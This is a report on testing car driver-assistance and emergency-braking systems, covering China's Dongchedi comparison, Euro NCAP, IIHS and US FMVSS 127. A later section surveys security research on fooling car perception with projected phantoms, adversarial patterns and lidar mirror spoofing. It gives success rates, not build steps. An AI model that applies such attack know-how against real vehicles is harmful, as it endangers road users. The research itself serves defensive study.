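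Comparisons within the test also suggest that the number of sensors alone doesn't determine how well a car performs. Aito's M9, with the brand's most sophisticated system, failed to avoid the truck, while the cheaper M7 avoided it. Electrek found that the Teslas did better in the town tests than other camera-only cars, so the lack of lidar cannot explain their good results. The Luxeed R7 and Avatr 12 came second and third in those tests. Both use driving software from Huawei, which sells its more capable versions with lidar.

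Many of the scenarios also depended little on measuring distance. A lidar can locate a scooter precisely, but the software still has to predict that it will change lanes. The Leapmotor's lidar may well have detected the truck, and the software may then have misjudged whether the truck was in the car's path.

The German motoring club ADAC also got mixed results when it drove six cars towards obstacles at 30 km/h in artificial rain, fog and glare, the Russian magazine Za Rulem reported in 2026. A Nio with cameras, radar and lidar reacted weakly or not at all in thick fog, and a camera-only Tesla earned a middling grade. ADAC concluded that calibration, the merging of sensor data and the software's logic matter more than the number of sensors. But each car came from a different maker, so this comparison has the same confound.

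To measure the effect of lidar, a tester would need the same model with and without it, running the same software version. Carmakers sell some models both ways, but the version without lidar often has simpler software too.

### Attempts and scoring

Dongchedi said that each car had one attempt at each scenario, but reports of the town runs suggest that this was not always so. At the entrance to the roundabout, the Model 3 first avoided a collision by driving into a lane for bicycles and pedestrians. On a second try it took the correct lane and gave way. Electrek lists four other scenarios that the Model 3 failed, so the remaining five, including the roundabout entrance, must be the five passes in its published score. Either the judges counted the second try, or they accepted the detour on the first.

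A Zeekr ended up in the bushes several times on the way to the child dummies, so it too must have had more than one try. Extra tries are reasonable when a car never reaches the hazard, but without clear rules for when to allow them, some cars get more chances than others.

People also had to decide what counted as a pass. A Xiaomi SU7 Ultra avoided a crash at the roundabout only because its system could not handle the situation and stopped the car at the entrance. In another scenario, with a broken-down car in the roundabout, no car collided with anything, yet the Model 3 still failed. The judges were evidently scoring more than collisions, which is sensible because a car that stops in the wrong place can cause a crash behind it. But two people could score the same footage differently, and none of the reports gives written criteria.

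Pass-or-fail marks also don't show how bad a failure was. A few cars slowed enough to hit the boar only lightly, while others barely slowed, and both groups got the same mark. Impact speed would distinguish the two groups without relying on anyone's judgement.

### Speed, following distance and timing

Dongchedi maintained that it tested all the cars under standardised conditions. According to ChinaEVHome, some bloggers objected that speed and following distance varied between models.

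Such differences can decide whether a car passes, even between cars with identical sensors and software. If the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 70 metres away, a car doing 100 km/h stops in 62 metres, assuming the same braking and half-second delay as before. A car doing 120 km/h hits the stopped car at about 58 km/h.

Whether this is unfair depends on whether the tester or the car set the speed and the gap. If a system follows too closely by default, the product has a fault that a test should expose. But if the tester selected a longer gap in one car's menu than in another's, the result partly measures the tester's choice. Testers could make the comparison fair by giving every car the same set speed, leaving the following distance at its factory setting, and publishing both.

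Timing also affects the results. If the crew released the boar half a second late, a car travelling at 120 km/h would be about 17 metres closer when the boar appeared. Scenarios with other moving vehicles are even harder to repeat. The truck and the crashed car did not move, so the results from those scenarios are probably the most comparable between cars. Commentators quoted in HK01's *懂車帝36款車輔助駕駛引爭議 Tesla未全通過 國產智駕通過率低* accepted that such a comparison could not reproduce every scene exactly, but thought it had given drivers a useful warning.

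Critics also alleged that testers had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Recordings of the pedals, steering and system status would largely settle the first claim.

These problems weaken the ranking much more than the general finding. They could explain the 24% highway pass rate only if the crew had made the hazards too hard for nearly every car. None of the six highway scenarios was physically impossible, since the Teslas passed five and at least one car avoided the boar, though bloggers called some conditions too extreme. The pass rate doesn't show how often cars would crash on ordinary roads, because Dongchedi chose difficult situations and left the braking to the cars.

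### Responses from carmakers and authorities

Elon Musk wrote on X that Tesla had come top "despite having no local training data" (TechNode, 2025). He attributed the lack of data to laws against exporting it. If he is right, Tesla's software carried over well to Chinese roads, but he is Tesla's chief executive, and the test did not examine his claim. Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president responsible for China, said that rankings were not the focus.

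The Harmony Intelligent Mobility Alliance, a group of brands that use Huawei's technology, acknowledged the test but declined to comment. An executive at GAC Toyota publicised the bZ3X's seven passes in the town tests, but added that even the best systems only assist the driver. Shao Mingfeng of Voyah, which had no car in the test, said the test had exposed an industry-wide problem with recognising non-standard obstacles. He called for mandatory national standards.

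Dongchedi defended its tests on 24 July, complaining that people were using the videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*. The company said it had meant to teach drivers about the limits of these systems, not to rank brands, but publishing a score for each car made a ranking almost inevitable. iChongqing reports that CCTV had by then edited its post about the video to remove the reference to a partnership.

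On the day the highway video came out, Wang Qiang, head of the traffic bureau at China's Ministry of Public Security, told a press conference that every "intelligent driving" system in cars on sale in China was still driver assistance, and that the driver was ultimately responsible. The government had been tightening supervision since a fatal crash in March.

China has since approved a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and combines track tests, road trials and a document review. The industry ministry began work on the standard in 2024, as Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) notes, so Dongchedi's 2025 test did not start the process.

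### Later tests and newer software

Dongchedi does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. The closest follow-up came later in 2025 from the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute, which ran thousands of tests on more than 40 models and concluded that Chinese systems had improved significantly. GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) lists several similar hazards, including a car ahead that disappears from the lane, animals crossing, and pedestrians and motorcycles in town. It gives no pass rates for individual cars, so readers can't check whether the models that did badly in July had improved.

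Dongchedi later changed how it handles disputes. In 2026 it tested the brakes on three cars of a luxury model built by Huawei and the carmaker JAC, and the brake-pedal brackets broke on all three. When critics questioned the method, it bought three more, kept them as sealed samples and brought in a notary, according to World Journal's *發實測影片後遭網暴 「懂車帝」擁5億用戶 不怕得罪車企*. An independent witness would have helped in July 2025, when much of the argument was about what the testers had done inside the cars.

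The July 2025 scores are for software that is now old. In May 2026 the Chinese technology site Yesky previewed major updates from Nio, Xiaomi, Xpeng, Li Auto and Huawei, and Huawei's included changes to collision avoidance. A buyer comparing these brands today would need new test results, preferably from several runs per car.

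## Track tests by safety bodies and regulators

After Dongchedi's 36-car test, bloggers complained that approach speeds varied, and people had to judge what counted as a pass. Safety bodies' and regulators' laboratories avoid both problems by using driving robots, measuring positions to within centimetres and scoring each run by rules published in advance. This makes the results repeatable and comparable between cars. But carmakers also know the obstacles in advance, and nearly all the obstacles represent vehicles or people. The European and US tests described here include no painted wall, log or fallen furniture.

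### How a Euro NCAP test runs

Euro NCAP is a European programme that gives new cars star ratings. The current rules for its main AEB tests are in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). A typical run goes as follows:

1. The laboratory prepares a new car. It beds in the brakes and tyres, and sets the collision warning to its middle setting. If the maker asks, it also drives the car for up to 100 km to calibrate the sensors.
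2. It puts a soft target in the car's path. There are standard targets for a car, a motorcyclist, a cyclist, an adult and a child. They follow an international standard, ISO 19206, which covers their size, their appearance and how strongly they reflect radar.
3. Robots steer the car and press the accelerator. The speed may be at most 1 km/h above the set value, and on a straight approach the car must stay within 5 cm of its planned path.
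4. In most scenarios the measured part of the run begins four seconds before the predicted collision. For a car approaching a stationary target at 50 km/h, this is 56 metres away.
5. If the car brakes by itself, the robot releases the accelerator once the speed has dropped by 5 km/h, so that the pedal doesn't override AEB.
6. The run ends when the car has stopped or matched the target's speed, when it hits the target, or when their paths separate. The laboratory converts the speed at impact into points.

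Step 5 removes a problem with Dirty Tesla's runs, in which the host sometimes pressed the accelerator until shortly before the obstacle.

The standard car target consists of foam panels under a cover printed with a picture of a car's bodywork, and it includes materials that give a realistic radar echo. Unlike a painted foam wall, it therefore looks like an obstacle to both the camera and the radar.

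The table gives some of the scenarios. In the faster runs at a stationary car, the carmaker can have the laboratory test the warning instead of AEB. A robot then imitates a driver by braking moderately 1.2 seconds after the warning.

| Scenario | Speed of the tested car | Speed of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 10–50 km/h (AEB), 60–80 km/h (warning) | 0 |
| Slower car ahead | 30–130 km/h | 20–70 km/h |
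| Car ahead brakes | 30–130 km/h | Same speed, one second ahead |
| Adult walks out from the near side, day and night | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Child emerges from behind parked cars, day and night | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Cyclist crosses from the far side | 10–60 km/h | 20 km/h |

In each scenario, testers also vary which part of the car would hit the target. A small overlap between the car and the target is harder for the system to handle, because the target is only partly in the car's path.

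The test track is much simpler than a road. Tests require a dry surface, no rain and at least a kilometre of visibility, and the car may not drive straight towards a low sun. The protocol prohibits overhead signs and bridges, nearby manhole covers, highly reflective surfaces and any background shape that resembles a vehicle. These rules make the runs repeatable, but they remove many of the things that cause false alarms on real roads.

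### Predictions, checks and points

Testing every combination of speed and overlap would take too long. The stationary-car scenario alone has 56, from eight speeds and seven positions. The maker therefore predicts the result of each one, and Euro NCAP picks a few at random to check. For the stationary car, it checks three from the standard range and two from an extended range of harder cases.

The laboratory runs each chosen combination once. If the car does worse than predicted, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car must match the prediction in both. If the maker gives its predictions without simulation evidence, the car gets 67% of its predicted points for matching the predictions in two of the three standard checks, and none for matching in only one.

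Random selection makes it risky for makers to exaggerate their results, but the sample is small. If a maker overstated the result for a fifth of the standard combinations, three random checks would miss this about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). For cases too dangerous for routine track tests, including all the head-on collisions, the maker must supply simulations or data from its own track.

Unlike Dongchedi's pass-or-fail marks, the scoring reflects how bad a failure was. In the 60 km/h test with a stationary motorcycle, for example, a car gets full marks for avoiding the collision, three-quarters for an impact at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h, a quarter at up to 30 km/h, and none above that.

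The protocol also allows a car to react differently depending on whether the driver is paying attention. An attentive driver may get a later warning and, in some harder cases, no intervention. For cars with this feature, the laboratory either uses a driver whom the car classifies as distracted or covers the cabin camera. Amateur testers rarely control for this. Someone who watches a wall throughout the approach may get a later response from such a car than someone looking at a phone.

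### Reflective clothing and pedestrian detection

In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a study of how pedestrian AEB responds to clothing. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, researchers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards an adult-sized dummy in the dark, with different amounts of street lighting. Top Gear Philippines reports that the cars travelled at 40 km/h. With a half-second response time, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from that speed, and ordinary headlights reach much farther.

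CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems* lists the four outfits:

- all black
- all white
- a fully reflective jacket with black trousers
- all black with reflective strips, placed like those on road workers' clothing

The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in more than four-fifths of their runs, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The reflective strips, which are meant to make a person easier to see, did not help the Honda and Mazda systems (Streetsblog USA, *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People in Reflective*, 2025).

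The collision totals cover all four outfits, so clothing can't be the only cause. If each outfit had a similar number of runs, the CR-V and CX-5 must also have hit the dummy often when it wore plain black or white. IIHS had already found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

The strips may have this effect because they reflect headlights so strongly that the camera records a few bright bands with almost nothing between them. A network trained on whole human figures may not recognise the bands as a person. Subaru's system uses two forward cameras for stereo vision, which may have helped the Forester. But the three cars also differ in their software and training data, so the study can't show that stereo vision helped.

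The study is especially useful because a buyer who relied on the CR-V's earlier IIHS rating would have had no warning that the car might miss a road worker. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025). In that test at night, the Forester had earned the highest rating, "superior", and the CR-V the second-highest, "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night.

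Road workers wear reflective strips every night, and safety campaigns recommend them to pedestrians. The test clothing lacked the bright yellow or orange fabric that usually goes with the strips, so the study doesn't cover a complete work uniform. The study is still stronger evidence about everyday risk than any painted-wall test, because drivers are much more likely to meet someone wearing reflective strips than a picture of a road.

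### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP had noticed the same kind of weakness. Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that makers can optimise a system for a few test points without making it equally good elsewhere. Palao works for Euro NCAP, so the programme is in effect criticising its own earlier tests.

In exploratory tests of four cars, laboratories changed one detail of a standard scenario at a time. They dressed the pedestrian dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, added traffic cones or a speed bump, parked a car beside the road, or turned the car target by 45 degrees. Some cars that scored well in the standard scenario did much worse after a small change, such as a few cones along the roadside. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting point caused problems more often than changes to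 its appearance or surroundings, though Palao and colleagues think it is too early to draw firm conclusions.

Since January 2026 the programme has dealt with the problem in two ways. It has expanded the list of combinations, so that the scenario with a braking car ahead now has 77 combinations of speed and overlap, where it once had four test cases in all. It has also added "robustness layers", which are controlled changes to a standard scenario:

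| What varies | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's control | A person steers instead of a robot | Random track checks |
| The target's movement | A pedestrian walks faster, starts closer or crosses at an angle | Random track checks |
| Clutter and hidden targets | Parked SUV, bins, bollards, poles, another pedestrian | Mainly the maker's data, with track checks possible |
| Darkness and headlight glare | A stopped car with its headlights on in the next lane | Mainly the maker's data, with track checks possible |
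| Weather and sun | Rain, fog, dirt on sensors, low sun | The maker's data |
| The target's type or appearance | Lorry, standing scooter, different colours or accessories | The maker's data |

The layers most relevant to unusual obstacles therefore get the least independent testing. For appearance, the maker reports how its system behaves in real driving, and Euro NCAP doesn't routinely check the report on a track. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" in this respect and describe the arrangement as transitional.

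These layers also carry few points. Robustness accounts for 6 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, split across every scenario and layer. Under the protocol's formula, a carmaker that ignored the appearance layer would lose only about 0.75 points. Palao and colleagues expect robustness to count for more in later versions, with the next major update due in 2029.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes a wall in its physical checks, but only to block the car's view. The wall is 8.5 metres long, stands beside the car's path and hides a cyclist until late in the approach, and the car has to brake for the cyclist. The bins, poles and bollards also stand beside the path, so the checks measure whether the system still responds to a familiar target among clutter, not whether the car would stop for a bin in its lane.

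### The US rule and its false-activation tests

Euro NCAP publishes ratings, and a carmaker can still sell a car that scores badly. The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, would instead set a legal minimum for nearly all new cars and light trucks.

The US safety standard FMVSS No. 127 requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) to stop a car without touching a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Stopping from that speed takes about twice the distance needed from 40 mph, the speed used in the painted-wall tests. AEB must also brake for a vehicle at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, though at the highest speeds it doesn't have to prevent the collision. The pedestrian tests are run in daylight and darkness.

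The rule also limits false alarms, with two tests at 50 mph (80 km/h). In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which is harmless but can return a strong radar echo. In the other, the car drives between two vehicles parked in the lanes on either side. The car fails either test if AEB adds more than 0.25 g of braking, a rate that slows a car by about 9 km/h each second.

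These tests catch systems that brake for any large metal object near their path, but they do little to test whether a camera system brakes for shadows, reflections or pictures. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, truck drivers told regulators that existing AEB on heavy vehicles had braked for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a bend. The car rule's tests include neither situation. Passing a few test runs also can't rule out rare false alarms.

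Euro NCAP checks for false alarms mainly by reviewing manufacturers' documents. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h before a collision, its manufacturer must submit a file showing that the system rarely brakes without reason. Euro NCAP may then run scenarios in which the car should not brake. This requirement appears to apply only to the head-on scenarios.

The US rule, FMVSS 127, is not yet binding on carmakers. NHTSA issued it in May 2024, amended it that November, and delayed the amendment's effective date in January 2025. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the lawsuit and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect, and in what form.

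On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large makers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small makers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the change as a decision, but the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

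NHTSA proposed the delay because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, AEB on many 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact with ordinary vehicles and pedestrians at high speed or in low light. Land Line quotes the agency's concern that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA has also asked for data on false alarms, which would help show how much makers can improve detection without making cars brake needlessly.

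### Tuning to known targets

IIHS ratings show how much a score can depend on the details of a test. Once most new cars had AEB, IIHS introduced a tougher test with higher speeds and added a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. Of the first ten small SUVs, IIHS rated only the Subaru Forester "good". Two were "acceptable", three "marginal" and four "poor".

Carmakers then improved quickly, according to *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash Prevention Test*, an article on Cars.com. It lists at least eight models rated "good" and seven rated "poor". Most of these models weren't in the first group of SUVs, so the two sets of results aren't a before-and-after comparison.

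When results improve rapidly after a new test is introduced, engineers may have made AEB better at detecting vehicles of all kinds, which is the test's purpose, or they may have adjusted it for the new speeds and targets. Better braking for a standard car target probably carries over to most real cars. The ratings don't show how much carries over to anything else, because the laboratory uses the same targets as the makers' engineers. IIHS's clothing study is a rare exception, because IIHS changed something the makers had no reason to prepare for.

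A good AEB rating also doesn't show how a Level 2 system will drive, because a robot or a person controls the car in these tests and AEB only has to intervene at the end. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately. According to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*, those tests cover speed assistance, cruise control, steering, collision avoidance and how clearly the carmaker explains the system's limits.

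Safety bodies could test cars with unfamiliar obstacles and still compare the results. A laboratory could prepare a pool of soft objects, such as a fallen tree, a sofa, an animal and a blank panel, and draw one at the start of each year. It would test every car with that object at the same speed and reveal the object only at the end of the year, so that makers could not tune their systems for it. The laboratory would need to match each object's radar echo to that of the real thing and include some runs without the object.

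## Security experiments with deceptive images

Laboratories that rate cars use targets that carmakers know in advance, while security researchers look for images that make a system fail. Some test the reverse of a painted wall by showing a car a picture that it mistakes for a real object. Others compute patterns that make a particular network miss an object or detect one that isn't there. Most of these experiments measure only whether a network mislabels an image, and such errors often don't change how the car drives.

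### Projected pedestrians and signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial systems with images projected or displayed on a screen, which they called phantoms. The systems were Tesla's Autopilot, on Model X cars with the HW3 or earlier HW2.5 computer, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that can warn the driver but cannot brake.

In one test, researchers projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the HW2.5 car towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car's display showed a person ahead, and the car slowed to 14 mph. This was a mild false alarm, since hard braking takes off 4 mph in about a quarter of a second.

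In another test, a television placed in the road to simulate a digital billboard played an advertisement with a stop sign briefly inserted in one corner. Autopilot stopped the HW3 car in the middle of the road. The team's accounts differ on how long the sign was visible, with 125 milliseconds in one and 500 in another. In a separate timing test, the Tesla detected every stop sign that stayed on a screen for more than 416 milliseconds, a duration so brief that a human driver could easily miss the sign. The Mobileye 630 gave false notifications for projected signs and for signs hidden in advertisements.

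The Model X also had a forward radar, which had no solid pedestrian to detect. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla let the camera trigger braking anyway, on a "better safe than sorry" policy. Requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle before braking would have prevented this false alarm, but it can also make a car miss a painted wall.

Later work showed that the trick also works in print, without a projector or a screen. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a printed advertisement containing a concealed road sign, which a Mobileye 630 PRO took for a real one. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes projected lane markings and obstacles among its attacks, and notes that the driving model correctly processes the image it receives. Checking the software for tampering would therefore not detect these attacks.

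No one appears to have published a repeat of the projection tests on an HW4 car or with FSD (Supervised). Tesla has changed its sensors and software since 2020, so the results may not apply to its current cars.

### A filter for projected signs

Nassi's team also proposed a countermeasure, GhostBusters, which checks each detected road sign before the car acts on it. Four small networks each examine one property:

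- how bright the sign is
- whether its surface looks like a sign or like bricks or leaves
- whether a sign makes sense in those surroundings
- how the sign and the scene around it move between frames, which gives an indication of depth

A fifth network combines their outputs. The team trained the system on dashcam images of real signs at night and of signs projected onto nine surfaces. On test images, it detected 99.4% of the projected signs without rejecting any real ones, compared with 97.6% for a single network performing the whole task. When the team added the system to seven sign detectors, the share of projections that deceived them fell from about 90% to below 1%.

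The absence of false rejections is weak evidence of reliability because the team set the threshold to produce that result. The test set had 5,108 images. If half showed real signs, zero false rejections would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1 in 850, and the true rate could be higher because of how the threshold was chosen. This rate matters because discarding a real stop sign as fake is more dangerous than stopping for a projection.

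GhostBusters also covers only signs. Depth is of limited use for detecting projected signs, since real signs are flat too. It should be more useful for detecting a projected pedestrian, whose image moves like the road surface it lies on.

### Ordinary pictures and optimised patterns

A projected pedestrian and a painted wall are both ordinary pictures. They deceive a driver-assistance system because they look like something real, and the person who makes them does not need to know how the car's software works.

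To make an optimised pattern, often called an adversarial pattern, an attacker uses a network whose workings they know. A program makes small changes to the pattern, measures how they affect the network's output, and keeps those that move the output towards a wrong answer. To a person, the result may look like noise or graffiti.

Carmakers don't publish their neural networks, so an attacker has two options. One is to extract the network from a car. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) notes that an earlier attack on Autopilot's lane detection depended on reverse engineering the system and reading its internal images. The other option is to compute the pattern on a publicly available network and hope that it also works on the car's. Researchers say that a pattern transfers when it works on both.

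An image designed to deceive one detector often fails on others. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several patterns meant to make detectors report a stop sign where there is none. An older pattern, computed to fool YOLO v3, a version of a popular family of object detectors, succeeded against it 98.6% of the time. The same pattern worked less than 5% of the time on most of the other detectors, and its average success rate over eight detectors was 17%.

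Their own method combines optimisation with an image generator and produces patterns that look more like logos or street art. These averaged 82.7% over the same eight detectors, and only 21% of people surveyed took them for real signs. The method probably transfers better because it uses features that many networks share. People recognise a stop sign mostly by reading the word, while the network depends more on shape and colour. When Ma and colleagues left the lettering out of their description of a stop sign, only 19% of people recognised the resulting image, but the detector still did 82% of the time. Its rate fell to 62% when they left out the shape and 69% when they left out the colour.

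A pattern computed to deceive one network may work even when copied inexactly. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) reports a proof-of-concept trial with a network that draws road boundaries from camera images. Researchers made a rough chalk copy of an optimised pattern on a real road, without matching its texture or colour, and the network added a false boundary much as it had for the digital original. The trial included too few scenes to estimate a success rate.

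### From a missed detection to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether patterns that hide a stop sign from a detector would make a car run the sign. They printed signs with patterns from earlier studies, filmed them from a real road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used these detection rates in a simulation of a car with a complete driving system, including software to track objects, plan a path and control the speed.

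The most effective pattern hid the sign from its detector in 71% of cases, and the five combinations of pattern and detector averaged about 45%. But the patterns never caused the simulated car to cross the stop line in ten runs at each speed tested between 25 and 35 mph.

One reason is that the 71% figure is misleading. It is a plain average over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLO v2, couldn't find an unaltered stop sign either. By the same measure, an unaltered sign would count as "hidden" 66% of the time.

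A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake for the line, so the pattern has to hide the sign before the car gets that close. One pattern hid the sign from YOLO v3 fairly well at long range, but the detector still found it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

Tracking makes the attack harder still, because a tracker keeps an object in memory when the detector misses it for a few frames. In one common setting, the tracker starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If frames are independent and a pattern hides the sign in half of them, the chance that the detector misses it in all six given frames is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If the pattern hides the sign in 95% of frames, the chance is 74%. A pattern can therefore score well frame by frame and still have almost no effect on the car.

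Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work at the distances that matter for braking. Stop-sign violations rose from zero to an average of about 70% of runs, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. The earlier zero was therefore due to a weakness of the older patterns, and the rest of the driving system does not reliably correct a detector's errors. In simulations where pedestrians wore a T-shirt printed with an older pattern, the car hit them in 47% of runs, though some of those collisions may have been due more to weak detectors than to the shirt.

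The simulation may also have overstated how protective tracking is. It dropped detections at random, frame by frame, but real misses tend to come in streaks because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Streaks make the tracker more likely to lose the sign.

Images meant to create a false obstacle are also limited by distance. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters on the road that camera-based detectors mistake for objects. They worked best at 9 to 10 metres. Farther away, the poster filled too little of the image, and nearer, part of it was out of view. *PHANTOM* (2025) used pictures that look right from only one viewpoint, and in simulation they began to deceive detectors at about 10 metres. A car at 50 mph covers 10 metres in 0.45 seconds, so it would pass over the picture before its brakes took effect. At 20 mph it would have 1.1 seconds, enough time to brake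 sharply and unnecessarily.

Newer driving networks that plan a path directly from images may have no separate list of tracked objects to limit the effect of such errors. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested several such planners on recorded drives with patches inserted into the images. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of plans with an unsafe time to contact rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. Because the drives were recordings, the test could not show whether the planner would have recovered a moment later.

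### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested deceptive signs on real vehicles in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading US brands, and drove them at 5 mph past signs on the roof of a car park. The signs carried patterns from three earlier attack methods, each computed on two public detectors. Because the cars could read different types of sign, there were 30 combinations in total, and the team ran each one three times.

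Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) hid the sign. In the original studies, the same methods had transferred to other academic detectors 51.6% of the time on average. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The cars read every unaltered sign.

The team attributes part of the gap to a form of memory it discovered in the cars. It showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four models still displayed the sign. Ordinary tracking would have dropped it within about three seconds, but these cars kept a sign stored until they had passed its position.

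If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a real sign is harder and faking one is easier. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a deceptive pattern has a 50% chance of fooling it each time. The pattern has about a 0.1% chance of hiding a real sign, because it must work all ten times, but about a 99.9% chance of planting a false one, because it only needs to work once.

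Memory can't be the whole explanation, because no pattern worked on the one car without it, and the car that two patterns fooled had it. The simplest remaining explanation is that most of the patterns did not suit the cars' networks.

The low speed may also have made the patterns less effective. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but 3.2 seconds at 35 mph, so a car on a real road would have far fewer chances to detect the sign. With only three runs per pattern, a pattern that never worked could still have a true success rate as high as 63%.

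Ma and colleagues tested the opposite attack, in which a pattern makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, on cars from two major brands. They drove past the pattern ten times in each set-up on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either ahead of the car or to one side, and tried to clear the car's memory between runs. In 97% of passes, the car displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or "children crossing" warning.

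The result is consistent with the calculations about memory, but it concerns what appeared on a screen, and the team did not report that either car braked. It studied braking only in simulation, where its pattern caused a needless stop in all ten runs and older patterns caused none. The new pattern was detectable from 30 metres, twice as far as an older one, which gave the car time to react.

| Test | Success on detectors alone | Success on a whole system |
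|---|---|---|
| Hiding a stop sign, older patterns (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 5–71% | 0% (simulated car) |
| The same, redesigned patterns | 62–88% | 10–100% (simulated car) |
| Hiding a sign (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | 51.6% | 6.7% (four production models) |
| Planting a false sign (Ma and colleagues, 2025) | 82.7% | 97% (two production cars, display only) |

Evidence from production cars is still limited, and none of it from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover braking or steering.

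### Cars that combine sensors

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) challenged the assumption that combining a camera with a lidar protects a car from deliberate attacks. The researchers optimised the shape of a solid object to mislead both sensors at once. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and methods of combining the sensors. It also worked when they 3D-printed an object and recorded it with a real camera and lidar.

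The result shows that the errors of two sensors can't be treated as independent when someone is trying to cause both. The attack needed a special shape, so it doesn't show that a lidar would miss a painted wall.

Lidar can also produce false images. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to redirect laser pulses. In runs at 8 km/h, a test vehicle using Autoware, an open-source driving system, detected a vehicle that wasn't there and stopped. Shop windows and polished lorries can also reflect pulses, but the researchers positioned their mirrors specifically to cause the false detection.

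Software may make little use of a second sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that when an attack removed 70% of the radar points, depth estimates became only slightly worse and object detection did not get worse at all. This is reassuring if a radar fails, but it may also mean that the networks rely almost entirely on the camera. In that case, the radar would do little to correct a camera misled by a picture.

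### Deliberate attacks and accidental failures

An attack demonstrates that some image causes an error, but not how often drivers will meet such an image. The attacker searched for the image, and a finely optimised pattern almost never appears on ordinary roads by chance. A success rate of 97% is the chance that a car misreads one particular pattern, and it can't be converted into errors per mile without knowing how often similar patterns occur.

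Ordinary pictures are much more common on roads than projections. Buses carry photographs of people, and billboards sometimes include road signs. Nassi's team found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, labelled people in advertisements as pedestrians. The weakness that the projections exposed could cause false alarms with no attacker involved. To estimate how many, researchers would have to drive past a large sample of real advertisements and count how often the car brakes.

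The chalk trial suggests that some ordinary road defects might have the same effect as optimised patterns. If a crude copy is enough, a crack or a tar seam of roughly the same shape might be too. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) provides a set of lane-detection tests based on cracks, repairs that resemble lane markings, tyre marks, guard rails and shadows. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how emergency vehicles' flashing lights affect object detectors, but leaves open whether Tesla's detectors have the same problem. Studies like these are better guides to accidents than studies of optimised patterns, because drivers meet such conditions every day.

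A failed attack is equally limited as evidence of safety. When 28 of 30 combinations failed to hide a sign, this showed that the patterns did not transfer, but not how the same cars would respond to a log or thick fog.

In ordinary driving, a car that stores the road signs it detects still has the speed limit if a lorry blocks its view of a sign after one second. But if the car briefly mistakes part of an advertisement for a sign, the same memory can preserve the error until the car has driven past.

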